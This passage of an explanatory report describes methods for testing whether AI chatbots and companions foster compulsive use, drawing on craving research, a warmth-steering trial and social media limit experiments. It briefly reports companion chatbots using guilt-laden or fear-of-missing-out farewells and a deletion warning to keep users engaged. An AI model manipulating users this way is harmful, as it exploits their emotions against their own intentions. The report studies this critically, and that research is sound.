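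Random assignment also helps test whether usefulness explains higher demand. If two versions use the same model and differ only in whether the chatbot asks people not to leave, both should be about equally useful for practical tasks, so higher demand for the version that asks them to stay would be hard to explain by usefulness. A feature such as memory makes a chatbot both more useful and more personal, so either could explain higher demand for a version that has it.

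Elastic demand does not show that a product is safe. Product B loses more than half its use at $1 an hour, but its users pay nothing, and they could be spending all 10 of their weekly hours on it when they meant to be asleep. For a free product, use at a price of zero matters most. A company that reported only a high α or a low breakpoint would be describing how its users might behave at prices they never face.

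## Craving, wanting and liking

Most people who use a free chatbot never face a price, so a tester also needs measures of motivation that don't depend on one. Researchers who study drugs and food ask people about both craving, a felt urge to use a product, and liking, the pleasure it gives them, because the theory of incentive sensitisation holds that the urge can grow while the pleasure does not. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in their four-week chatbot trial, but whether they found it depends largely on how they measured wanting.

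### Craving ratings and scales

The simplest measure is a single question, such as "How strong is your urge to talk to the chatbot right now?", with answers from 0 to 100. A rating in a laboratory reveals little about evenings at home, so researchers also send questions to people's phones during the day. For a companion product, a tester could do the following:

1. Send each participant five prompts a day for a week, at random times when they are normally awake.
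2. At each prompt, ask how strong the urge is, how pleasant a conversation would be, and whether they intend to use the chatbot in the next two hours.
3. Check the logs to see whether they opened it in those two hours.
4. After each conversation, ask how much they enjoyed it.

Suppose one user answers all 35 prompts and rates the urge above 60 at 10 of them. They open the chatbot in the two hours after 7 of those 10 prompts (70%) and after 5 of the other 25 (20%). If they had said at 4 of the 7 prompts that they did not intend to use the chatbot, those four occasions would be the best evidence of compulsive use in the data.

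The prompts can affect the results by reminding people of the chatbot. A tester can reduce this effect by also asking about other activities, such as messaging a friend or watching videos, and can measure it by sending some participants fewer prompts. People may also ignore prompts while absorbed in a conversation with the chatbot, so the tester should check whether missed prompts coincide with use.

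Longer scales have several questions about the same craving. The General Food Cravings Questionnaire has a trait version, about how a person usually feels, and a state version, about how they feel right now. *Emotion regulation training in the treatment of obesity in young adolescents*, a trial protocol, bases three diary items on these questionnaires. For one item, the young person answers on a scale from 1 to 5 whether eating would have made them feel less miserable on a bad day.

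Replacing "eating" with "talking to the chatbot" would make the item measure expected relief rather than an urge. Someone might correctly believe that a conversation would cheer them up, yet feel no urge to have one. A tester should report the two separately. The state version suits a trial better because it can show a change from one week to the next.

### Cue-reactivity tests

A cue-reactivity test measures how people respond to reminders of a product. Researchers might show a smoker a lit cigarette and then a pencil, and record craving, heart rate or sweating after each. The difference between the two responses is the reaction to the cue.

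For a companion product, the cue could be a message from the user's companion, and the neutral comparison a message of similar length from a weather app. The cue reaction is the rise in craving after the companion's message minus the rise after the weather message. Suppose that after four weeks, craving among users of a warm version rises by 30 points after the companion's message and 8 after the weather message, a cue reaction of 22. Among users of a plain version, the rises are 18 and 8, a cue reaction of 10. If the two groups reacted alike before the trial, the warm version has added 12 points more to the cue reaction than the plain version has. New users are especially useful for this test because a companion's name and picture mean nothing to them at the start.

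Some cue tests avoid self-report by measuring attention, but they can easily miss a craving. Arumäe, Kreegipuu and Vainik (2019), in *Assessing the Overlap Between Three Measures of Food Reward*, showed 39 women rapid series of 17 pictures, each for a tenth of a second, and asked them to spot a vehicle turned on its side. A picture of food or a household object appeared shortly before the vehicle. If food captured the women's attention, they should have missed the vehicle more often after food pictures, especially when hungry. They answered correctly on 66% of the food trials after fasting and 64% after breakfast, and did about as well after pictures of household objects. If an AI company used a test like this and found no reaction to its app icon, it would learn very little. Testers should first show that the test can detect a known craving, such as hunger.

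### The Leeds Food Preference Questionnaire

The Leeds Food Preference Questionnaire measures wanting and liking separately. Finlayson and colleagues developed it in the UK in 2007, according to *Association of Salty and Sweet Taste Recognition with Food Reward*. It usually has two parts:

- **Ratings.** People see one food at a time and rate how much they want it now and how pleasant it would be to taste some.
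- **Forced choices.** People see two foods and choose the one they most want to eat now, as quickly as they can.

Arumäe and colleagues used 16 foods, sorted into four groups by taste (sweet or savoury) and fat content (high or low). Pairing each food with every food from the other groups gives 96 choices. *Examination of food reward and energy intake under laboratory and free-living conditions* explains that the computer also times each response without drawing attention to it. Researchers use these times to estimate "implicit wanting", on the theory that people choose faster when they want something more. According to *Response inhibition training as an intervention to modify liking and wanting*, the usual score also takes into account how often people choose or pass over each kind of food.

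A chatbot version could replace the four groups of foods with four activities: talking to the companion, messaging friends, watching short videos and listening to music. With four pictures of each, the companion would appear in 48 of the 96 choices. The following simplified scoring method shows how speed can matter:

1. Divide the person's average response time by the time they took on each choice. If the average is 1.2 seconds, a choice that takes 0.8 seconds scores 1.5 and one that takes 1.5 seconds scores 0.8.
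2. Count the score as positive if they chose the companion and negative if they passed it over.
3. Add the scores and divide by 48.

A person who chooses the companion 30 times at 0.8 seconds each, and passes it over 18 times at 1.5 seconds each, scores (30 × 1.5 − 18 × 0.8) ÷ 48 = 0.64. Someone who makes the same choices but always takes 1.2 seconds scores (30 − 18) ÷ 48 = 0.25. The first person appears to want the companion more, although both chose it equally often.

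The choice of alternatives strongly affects what the test can measure. If all 16 pictures showed AI products, a person who had come to want all of them more would get the same score as before, because each choice of one product counts against another. Even if some pictures show other activities, a higher score could mean that the person wants the companion more or wants everything else less.

### Whether craving predicts use

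Craving predicts later drug use. In *Association of Drug Cues and Craving With Drug Use and Relapse*, Vafaie and Kober (2022) combined 237 studies and found that a one-unit increase in measures of craving or cue reactions was associated with about twice the odds of later use or relapse. For someone with a 20% chance of relapse, doubling the odds would raise it to about 33%. The evidence for food is similar but weaker. In *Food cue reactivity and craving predict eating and weight gain*, Boswell and Kober (2016) combined 45 reports and found an average correlation of 0.33, so craving and cue reactions accounted for about 11% of the variation in eating and weight.

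Arumäe and colleagues offered the fasting women waffles, peanuts, raisins and pretzels after the computer tasks and let them eat as much as they wanted for 15 minutes. Women who had given higher ratings ate more calories, with a correlation of 0.45 for wanting and 0.39 for liking. The women had also squeezed a handle to show how strongly they wanted each food, but the force they used did not clearly predict how much they ate. Physical effort may predict what people will work for better than it predicts how much they consume when the product is free and within reach, as a chatbot usually is.

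A craving that predicts use is not necessarily a sign of compulsion, since hunger also predicts eating. In the food study, wanting correlated with grip force across the women much more strongly after breakfast (0.54) than after fasting (0.10). The researchers suggested that individual differences are easier to see when people are not hungry. A tester could similarly look for stronger evidence of compulsion by asking about the urge to continue right after a long conversation, or after a programmer has finished the task they opened an assistant for.

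### Whether people can report wanting and liking separately

Changes in the women's ratings of wanting and liking between the two sessions were very strongly correlated (r = 0.92). Average wanting fell from 53 out of 100 after fasting to 32 after breakfast, and average liking fell from 55 to 39. Arumäe and colleagues concluded that the two ratings and the grip task probably measure the same thing.

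Part of the problem may be that the Leeds question about liking asks how pleasant a food *would* be, and people may answer based on how much they want it. A rating of how pleasant something was, given right after having it, is closer to the theory's meaning of liking. Ratings can also miss wanting that people are not aware of.

The Leeds questionnaire covertly times responses to try to solve this, but the results are mixed. Response times averaged 1,208 milliseconds after fasting and 1,211 after breakfast, so they did not show an effect of hunger. This was a hard test, because Arumäe and colleagues did not weight the times by choices, and hunger could have increased wanting for both foods in each pair. Implicit wanting is also less consistent from one test to the next, with a reliability of 0.6–0.7 compared with 0.8–0.9 for rated liking.

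Other studies have found that one score can change without the other. In *Food Liking but Not Wanting Decreases*, women with overweight or obesity lost at least 5% of their body weight, and their liking for food fell while their wanting did not. However, the researchers measured wanting with forced choices between foods, which cannot easily show a general decline in wanting. The ten-year study of drinkers that Robinson and Berridge cite is better evidence, because the drinkers rated their own wanting and liking, and wanting rose while liking stayed level. The ratings may take years of heavy use to diverge, in which case a week of breakfasts in healthy women would not show the difference, and a month of chatbot use might not either.

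Testers can use usage logs to check what people report. Bonometti and colleagues trained their model on more than three million records from video games, and it predicted the intensity of later play better than competing methods. A tester could estimate wanting from how soon people return to a chatbot and how long they stay, and ask them about liking after each conversation. The two measures would then be less likely to agree just because the same person answered two similar questions. But logs also include useful visits, so the estimate would work better for companion products than for assistants.

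### How Kirk and colleagues varied the dose

Kirk and colleagues varied how much "relationship-seeking" behaviour a chatbot showed users, including humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and increasingly personal disclosures. They trained a steering vector on pairs of warm and cold replies. They then applied it at five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers. Negative values made the chatbot colder and more formal, and 0 left it unchanged. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the replies as steadily warmer as the value increased, and the replies remained coherent.

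In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of the five versions, to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them returned for a follow-up survey five weeks later. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions within each study but did not randomly assign them to a study, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are weaker evidence than comparisons between versions.

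The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones over the month. All the measures ran from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
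| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

Most of these effects were greatest at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was about as warm as a setting of 0.27. Of the five versions tested, the unchanged and moderately warm ones were the closest to the commercial products people were using. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed whether the chatbot had it.

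Emotional topics themselves raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points compared with policy debates. A month after a single session, neither warmth nor emotional topics had a clear effect on this intention, so repeated use seems to matter.

Over the month, the warm versions had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, or on one of loneliness and social connection. People felt slightly better just after a conversation with a warm version than with a cold one, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank with repetition. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers suspect this difference reflects a missed benefit more than direct harm, because emotional health improved among people who discussed policy for a month, compared with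 people who had only one session, but hardly changed among those who discussed emotions.

### Liking fell slightly as sadness rose

Over 20 sessions, the warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points to 4. Slightly more than half of this change came from rising ratings of the cold versions, and the rest from people tiring of the warm ones. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or 3.6 points over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, while ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or 3.2 points. People still found the warm versions more engaging at the end of the month.

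The main measure of wanting was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which the researchers call separation distress. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and the gap between the warmest and coldest versions widened by about 1.2 points a week.

People can be sad that something is over without craving more of it, as at the end of a holiday, and that sadness could equally be a sign of liking. Kirk and colleagues also report that the last week drove the rise, when participants were about to lose daily access. In the first three weeks, the statement referred to a weekend's break, but in the last week it referred to a permanent goodbye. The higher scores may reflect this change more than a desire that had been growing all month.

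The researchers also asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, a question closer to craving. They combined it with an item on acting on the AI's advice to form the reliance score, which warmth raised by only 2.7 points. A repeat of the trial should report answers to the craving question separately, and ask it every day so that the final week does not dominate the trend.

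### The goodbye test

At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time without earning them anything. The 44% who chose to say goodbye reported much more separation distress than the others (66 points compared with 36).

This test measures behaviour, but saying goodbye to an AI may partly reflect politeness. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which suggests that politeness alone does not explain the result. But the groups were not randomly formed, and people may feel more obliged to say goodbye after 20 conversations than after one. Goodbye rates also did not differ clearly between warm and cold versions overall. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version, but were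 also frequent with the coldest one. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions.

A more direct test of wanting would be to give everyone free access for another week and count who came back. Participants would get something they wanted by returning, whereas saying goodbye gives them only a last exchange.

### Wanting more while liking less

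Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals whose wanting and liking had moved in opposite directions. For each person, they estimated one trend for separation distress and another for how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They found that 23.0% of people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, and described this as a signal of dependency forming.

That share is no larger than expected by chance. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both (0.682 × 0.411). The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each group.

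| Profile | Observed | Expected if the trends were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting and liking both rose | 45.2% | 40% |
| Wanting rose, liking fell | 23.0% | 28% |
| Wanting fell, liking rose | 13.8% | 19% |
| Wanting and liking both fell | 18.1% | 13% |

Wanting and liking therefore tended to move together, as they do for food. The profile also depends only on the direction of each trend. A person whose liking fell from 80 to 76 while their sadness rose from 10 to 13 would fit the profile, even though they still enjoyed the chatbot and would hardly miss it.

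The comparison between randomly assigned groups is much better evidence, because chance should affect them all alike. The researchers express the difference as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (rate in the exposed group − rate in the comparison group)

| Comparison | Number needed to harm | One-sided p-value |
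|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold version | 23 | 0.025 |
| Emotional topics or policy debates | 23 | 0.015 |
| Warm version with emotional topics, or cold version with policy debates | 11 | 0.002 |

For warmth alone, the rates were 24.9% and 20.6%, so the number needed to harm is about 23 (1 ÷ 0.043). This estimate is imprecise. With about 800 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.2 to 8.4 percentage points, so the number needed to harm could be anywhere from 12 to more than 400. The result for warmth and emotional topics together is stronger, and that combination is closest to how people use companion products.

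Even a real difference between the groups might have little to do with wanting. Ratings of the warm versions started higher and then fell, while ratings of the cold ones rose, so liking would have fallen for more people in the warm groups even if warmth had no effect on wanting. Some of the extra cases may be people for whom the novelty wore off. To settle this, researchers would need to report how often wanting rose and how often liking fell in each group, and count someone as a case only if each change reached a minimum size.

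The trial gives good evidence that a warm chatbot makes people sadder when conversations end and more interested in AI companionship, but only weak evidence that wanting separates from liking. A summary of a talk by Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes "addiction-like patterns" in the AI Security Institute's longitudinal research, in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the same institute, are more cautious. They point out that larger doses of a drug usually strengthen dependence, whereas their warmest chatbot put people off. They add that severe dependence involves continued use despite harm, and suggest that their results fit a milder pattern in which chatbot use crowds out healthier activities.

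They also acknowledge that their model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and that their sample represented the general population, so they could learn little about the most vulnerable users. They tested whether vulnerable groups responded more strongly to particular features, but none of the 104 tests remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Vulnerable people seemed more susceptible whichever version they had.

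### Later evidence

No direct replication of the trial appears to have been published. The closest later work is *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to the AI increased its appeal even among people who had first preferred a human.

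This supports the finding that using AI can increase the desire to use it again, but the increase may not be a sign of compulsion. People who talked to the AI rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. They may have wanted it more because they had learned that they liked it, which is the opposite of wanting without liking. They also made the choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect might have faded later.

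Shi and colleagues tested for a longer-lasting change among the 981 people who completed the MIT and OpenAI trial. Daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans only when the topics were personal. This agrees with the UK trial, which used a different chatbot and a separate sample and found a larger effect for emotional topics. But Shi and colleagues measured whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues, and a person can prefer AI for that without craving it.

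Neither month-long trial had a group without a chatbot, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial that did. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and those with an AI consulted it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less satisfying. If that effect lasts, users could come to prefer a chatbot because other people had become less appealing, even if they liked the chatbot no more than before. Testers should therefore ask people to rate how much they want and like time with friends, as well as the product.

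Dedicated users may also differ from volunteers who talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a day. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants described the relationship as like a drug they could not quit, yet they reported better well-being, fewer symptoms of mental health disorders and new social skills. With a small sample and no comparison group, the study cannot show that the companions caused any of this. But it suggests that a test for compulsive use should not require enjoyment to fall, because someone can enjoy a product as much as ever and still be unable to stop using it when they want to.

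## Loss of control over use

A person who enjoys a chatbot can still use it more than they mean to. Testers can measure this by asking people how much they intend to use a product, logging how much they actually use it, and offering them ways to limit their use. Economists have run such experiments on social media and online games. Most of the evidence on AI still comes from people's own accounts of failing to stop.

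### Intended and actual use

A tester can ask the two questions suggested for purchase tasks again each morning, then compare the answers with the logs:

- **Wanted use:** "How many minutes would you like to spend with the chatbot today?"
- **Expected use:** "How many minutes do you think you will spend?"

Suppose someone wants to spend 30 minutes with an AI companion, expects to spend 45, and spends 50 according to the logs. They spent 20 minutes more than they wanted to, and they expected 15 of those minutes. A tester who asked only about expected use would find a gap of 5 minutes and miss the other 15.

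Allcott and colleagues found a similar pattern in their social media experiment. Participants who were given no help to cut down underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, or about 4%. Yet when other participants could set time limits for themselves, their use fell by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. People could therefore foresee most of their loss of control.

The timing of the questions also matters. The Behavioural Insights Team found that online gamblers can enter "hot" states in which emotion makes it harder to stay within their intended limits. If chatbot users enter similar states, a plan they make in the middle of an absorbing conversation may already reflect the urge to continue. Stating a plan might itself reduce use, so testers should ask every group the same questions.

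The average overrun should include days when people use the product less than planned. If someone wants 30 minutes a day and logs 25, 30, 55, 30, 80, 35 and 25 minutes over a week, they use 280 minutes against a plan of 210, an average overrun of 10 minutes a day. A person who alternates between 20 and 40 minutes keeps to the same plan on average. Counting only the days over 30 minutes would give that person an average overrun of 5 minutes a day.

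People also change their plans for good reasons, such as a friend's illness or a new deadline. The next morning, the tester can ask them whether they are glad they spent the extra time, and separately report the minutes they regret.

### Failed attempts to cut down

Questionnaires ask people to remember failed attempts to cut down, but a tester can record them as they happen. Each Sunday, participants say whether they intend to use the product less in the coming week and by how much. The attempt fails if use falls by less than, say, half the planned amount. Someone who plans to go from 60 minutes a day to 30 but only gets down to 50 has failed.

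Studies should report the users who tried and failed to cut down as a share of everyone assigned to a version, not just of those who tried. Suppose 40 of 100 users of a warm companion try to cut down and 24 fail, while 10 of 100 users of a plain one try and 7 fail. The failure rate among those who tried is lower for the warm version (60% against 70%), but 24% of all its users tried and failed, compared with 7% for the plain version.

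Testers should also log deleted accounts, reinstallations and anything the company does to discourage people from leaving. According to the University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Character.AI shows people who try to delete their accounts a pop-up warning that they will lose "the love we shared". If someone keeps their account after seeing that warning, the product's design may have contributed to their failure to quit.

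### The social media experiment

Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the study's purpose. Participants installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded the app on screen every five seconds. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day. The researchers then tested a bonus and a limit, assigning each at random and independently of the other.

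The bonus paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. The researchers announced it three weeks in advance and kept logging use for six weeks after it ended.

| Period | Change in daily use compared with people who had no bonus |
|---|---|
| Three weeks between the announcement and the bonus | −5 minutes |
| Three weeks of payment | −56 minutes (39%) |
| First three weeks after payment | −19 minutes |
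| Fourth to sixth weeks after payment | −12 minutes (8%) |

People could set a daily time limit for each app. Any change took effect the next day, so raising a limit did not give them more time that day. Most could "snooze" a limit to get more time after a randomly assigned delay of up to 20 minutes, but the rest could not snooze.

Nobody was paid to set limits, but 89% of people with access set limits strict enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. If people had strictly obeyed their limits, the limits would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use. The actual reduction was smaller mainly because people snoozed the limits.

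To measure how much people valued the limits, the researchers asked them to make a series of choices between keeping the limits for three more weeks and giving them up for a payment, which ranged from $20 to below $0. A small random group received what they had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, people would forgo $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58% would forgo some money, and 20% would forgo more than $10.

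The survey answers also suggest that the limits addressed a real problem. People given either the limit or the bonus reported less mindless use, less lost sleep and fewer occasions when they used their phones for longer than intended. The survey measures improved two to three times as much among people who started with above-average addiction scores.

However, Allcott and colleagues guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had less effect. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic and before short videos became so common on social media.

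### How the bonus identifies habit and the limit identifies self-control problems

A simplified version of the researchers' model divides daily use into four parts:

use = planned use + habit + temptation − (price response × price)

Planned use is the amount a person would choose in advance if past use had no effect. Habit is the extra use caused by past use. Temptation is the extra use a person chooses in the moment but would not have chosen in advance. The price response is how many minutes use falls for each $1 increase in its hourly price. The bonus acts as a price because people lose $2.50 of it for every hour they spend on social media.

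While the payments last, they measure how use responds to price. When they stop, both groups face the same price again and, because of random assignment, should have the same planned use and temptation on average. Any remaining difference in use must come from habit. The limit leaves the price unchanged and blocks use beyond what people chose the day before. If it works perfectly, the fall in use equals the use caused by temptation.

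Allcott and colleagues estimated the effects as follows:

1. The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day at $2.50 an hour, so the price response is 56 ÷ 2.50, or 22.4 minutes per dollar.
2. In the first three weeks after payment, 19 of the 56 minutes remained, so 34% of the reduction carried over.
3. The limit cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in its first three weeks. Dividing by 22.4 gives a temptation of about $1.09 an hour, after allowing for rounding. A charge of that size would bring people down to the use they had planned.
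4. Habit makes the long-run effect larger. One extra minute a day for three weeks adds about 0.34 minutes in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and smaller amounts later, for a total of 0.49. Those minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the full multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or 1.96.
5. Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of the original 153.

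The researchers therefore attribute 31% of use to self-control problems, although the largest reduction they observed from limits was 16%. Under their model, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, perhaps because people lost the motivation to use the limits. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely when people could snooze them. The 31% is a reasonable estimate of the long-run effect, but it is less certain than the measured 16%.

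The effect also varied widely between participants. In Allcott and colleagues' model, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A product tester should report a distribution like this, because a small average effect could come from a few people who have lost control almost completely.

### Limits in an online game

Fewer people used limits in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2018), an experiment that offered players voluntary ways to restrict their play. About 25% used them, and these players had previously played longer and more often than the rest. Half of those who used the limits did so about 60% of the time or more.

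Offering limits made sessions 2.8% shorter and 6.1% less frequent on average. These averages include the three-quarters of players who never used the limits. If the offer affected only the quarter who used them, their sessions became about 24% less frequent (6.1 ÷ 0.25).

Players who were offered limits also kept playing the game for 5.5% more weeks. Combining the three averages suggests that total play fell by only about 4% (0.972 × 0.939 × 1.055 = 0.963). Acland and Chow suggest that limits may have made the game more rewarding. If so, a company could offer limits without losing much business. Testers therefore can't assume that someone who stays with a product for longer has lost control over their use.

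### What refusing a limit means

People may refuse a limit because they have no trouble stopping, because they are unaware that they have a problem, or because they know they have one but can't bear the thought of the app locking. In Allcott's model, people underestimated their temptation by about 25%, so many would choose weaker limits than they needed.

Ek and Samahita (2023) found direct evidence of this in an experiment with tempting YouTube videos. Some people committed more than they needed to, but more people committed too little, and the total losses from too little commitment were larger. *When Commitment Fails* shows that people who accept a restriction can still fail. Low-income savers in that study chose their own savings plans and penalties for missing payments, and 55% defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too small to change their behaviour.

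People may also accept a limit without needing one, because they are curious, confused or eager to please the researchers. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2021), Carrera, Royer and colleagues studied contracts that committed people to going to the gym. When the researchers made people more aware of their tendency to break plans, demand for the contracts fell. If people had wanted the contracts mainly because they knew about this tendency, demand should have risen. Allcott and colleagues argue that this criticism applies less to their experiment, because people kept their limits for 12 weeks and those who relied on the limits more also reported more difficulty controlling their use.

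A tester can combine each person's decision with the logs:

| | Keeps to wanted use | Regularly exceeds wanted use |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses a limit** | Probably no problem | May be unaware of the problem or unwilling to lose access |
| **Accepts a limit** | May be curious, cautious or trying to please | Probably aware of a problem |

The group in the top right needs a second test. The tester could show these people a record of their planned and actual use, then offer the limit again. If many now accept, lack of awareness was probably part of the reason they refused. The tester could also ask some of them to try a limit for a week and then decide whether to keep it.

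The bonus can also show whether users want more self-control. Suppose a user expects to earn $30 from a bonus for cutting down. Someone with no self-control problem should prefer a guaranteed $30, which requires no effort. Choosing the bonus over a guaranteed $35 suggests that the user wants the added pressure to cut down. In Allcott's experiment, 24% of people said they valued the bonus for this reason even though it might pay them less.

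### A version for AI companions and assistants

To judge a product's design, a tester needs to combine limits with different versions of the product. Suppose the tester randomly assigns people to a warm or a plain companion, and within each group offers limits to half. After four weeks, average daily use might be:

| | Without limits | With limits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm version | 50 minutes | 35 minutes | 15 minutes |
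| Plain version | 35 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |

People use the warm version for 15 minutes a day more than the plain one, but some of them may want that extra time. Limits reduce daily use of the warm version by 10 minutes more than they reduce use of the plain one, which is better evidence of loss of control. To detect that 10-minute difference, the trial needs about 785 people in each of the four groups if daily use has a standard deviation of 50 minutes.

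The logs need to record the start and end of each session, the time of each message, and any notifications, limits, snoozes and deletions. The tester usually doesn't need to read conversations. Phone Dashboard worked only on Android and could not track computer use, which would be a serious gap for an assistant that people use at work. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) used a browser extension to block a list of AI sites and also collected ChatGPT's list of each person's recent conversations. Such a list can reveal use on a device that the extension doesn't cover, if the person uses the same account.

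The tester should add up a person's time across all AI products, counting overlapping minutes once. A person who uses an assistant on a laptop from 9:00 to 9:40 and a companion on a phone from 9:30 to 9:50 has used AI for 50 minutes, not 60. The tester can treat a session as over after five minutes without activity. If an AI agent works alone for three hours, the tester should count only the time the person spends giving instructions, checking progress or reading results.

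**Required and regretted use.** People using an assistant can plan to stop when they finish a task, such as a budget, as well as at a set time. After each session, they tap one of three answers: the work required it, they chose it and are glad, or they chose it and wish they had stopped sooner. If someone uses an assistant for 120 minutes, of which 90 were required, 20 were chosen and welcome, and 10 were chosen and regretted, the 10 regretted minutes are the main result. Limits and bonuses should apply only to use outside required work, or people could lose income by taking part.

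Members of Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous (ITAA), a support group modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous, make a similar distinction. According to ITAA's *Recovering from AI Addiction*, some give up AI entirely, while others use it only when their work requires it. But work can become an excuse, so the tester should check whether "required" sessions continue long after the task is complete.

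**Switching.** A limit on one product may shift use to others. In Allcott's experiment, the limits increased use of other phone apps by 12 minutes a day, about half the time they cut from social media. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps. A single limit should therefore cover all companion products and role-play in general assistants, and a bonus should reward reductions in total use across them.

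Testers can't prevent all switching, since people can borrow a device or open a new account, but they can measure it. If a limit cuts use of one companion by 20 minutes a day and use of other chatbots rises by 12, total use falls by only 8. It may be useful to limit only the tested product for another group. If they happily move to a different chatbot, the first product's own design probably does little to keep them using it.

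*SwitchTube* (2026) cites earlier research in which stricter tools generally reduced screen time more, and notes that people can easily ignore the limits in Apple's Screen Time. So if a weak limit doesn't reduce use, that is poor evidence that users are in control. A tester could randomly vary the delay before people can override a limit, as Allcott and colleagues did.

In a habit test, people who use an assistant less after a bonus ends may have broken a habit, but they may also have forgotten how to use it well or found another tool. The tester should ask what replaced the assistant and check whether they still complete the same work.

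### Break reminders and goodbyes

A break reminder can help show why someone has gone over their planned time. Suppose 400 sessions with a companion product reach the user's chosen stopping time, and the product shows a reminder in a random half of them. Within five minutes, 80 of the 200 sessions with a reminder end, compared with 30 of the 200 without one. The reminder ended about 50 more sessions, probably because those users had lost track of time. If users in the 120 sessions that continue after a reminder say they want to stop, but then talk for another half hour, that is much better evidence of compulsive use than losing track of time.

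The wording of a reminder affects what the test measures. "You planned to stop at 10:30" reminds people of their own intention, while "You have been chatting for an hour" may make them feel that an hour is too long. A tester could compare each reminder with no reminder. Reminders may lose their effect as people learn to dismiss them, so testers should report results from the first and fourth weeks separately.

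When users say goodbye, a tester can tell that they intend to stop without having to ask. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six randomly assigned replies, including a plain farewell, a complaint that the person was leaving too early, and one that played on the fear of missing out. A tester can use the same design to measure how many messages people send after saying goodbye and how long they stay. One longer conversation is not compulsive use, but if a reply repeatedly keeps people past the time they chose to leave, the product is partly causing the extra use.

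### What is known about AI

No published experiment appears to have offered chatbot users optional time limits and measured who kept them, or tested whether break reminders help people stop when they had planned to. So nobody can yet give a figure for AI comparable to the 31% for social media.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* comes closest to a test with payments. The study screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users, and 2,895 met its criteria, which included using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Participants were randomly assigned to abstain for 14 days or for one day. Because the payment required complete abstinence, the study can't show how much people would cut back at different prices or what limits they would choose for themselves. The sample also excluded anyone who would have refused the $40, which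 may include people who needed AI for work and those with the least control over their use. A future trial could test for habit by comparing the two groups' use for several weeks after the payments end.

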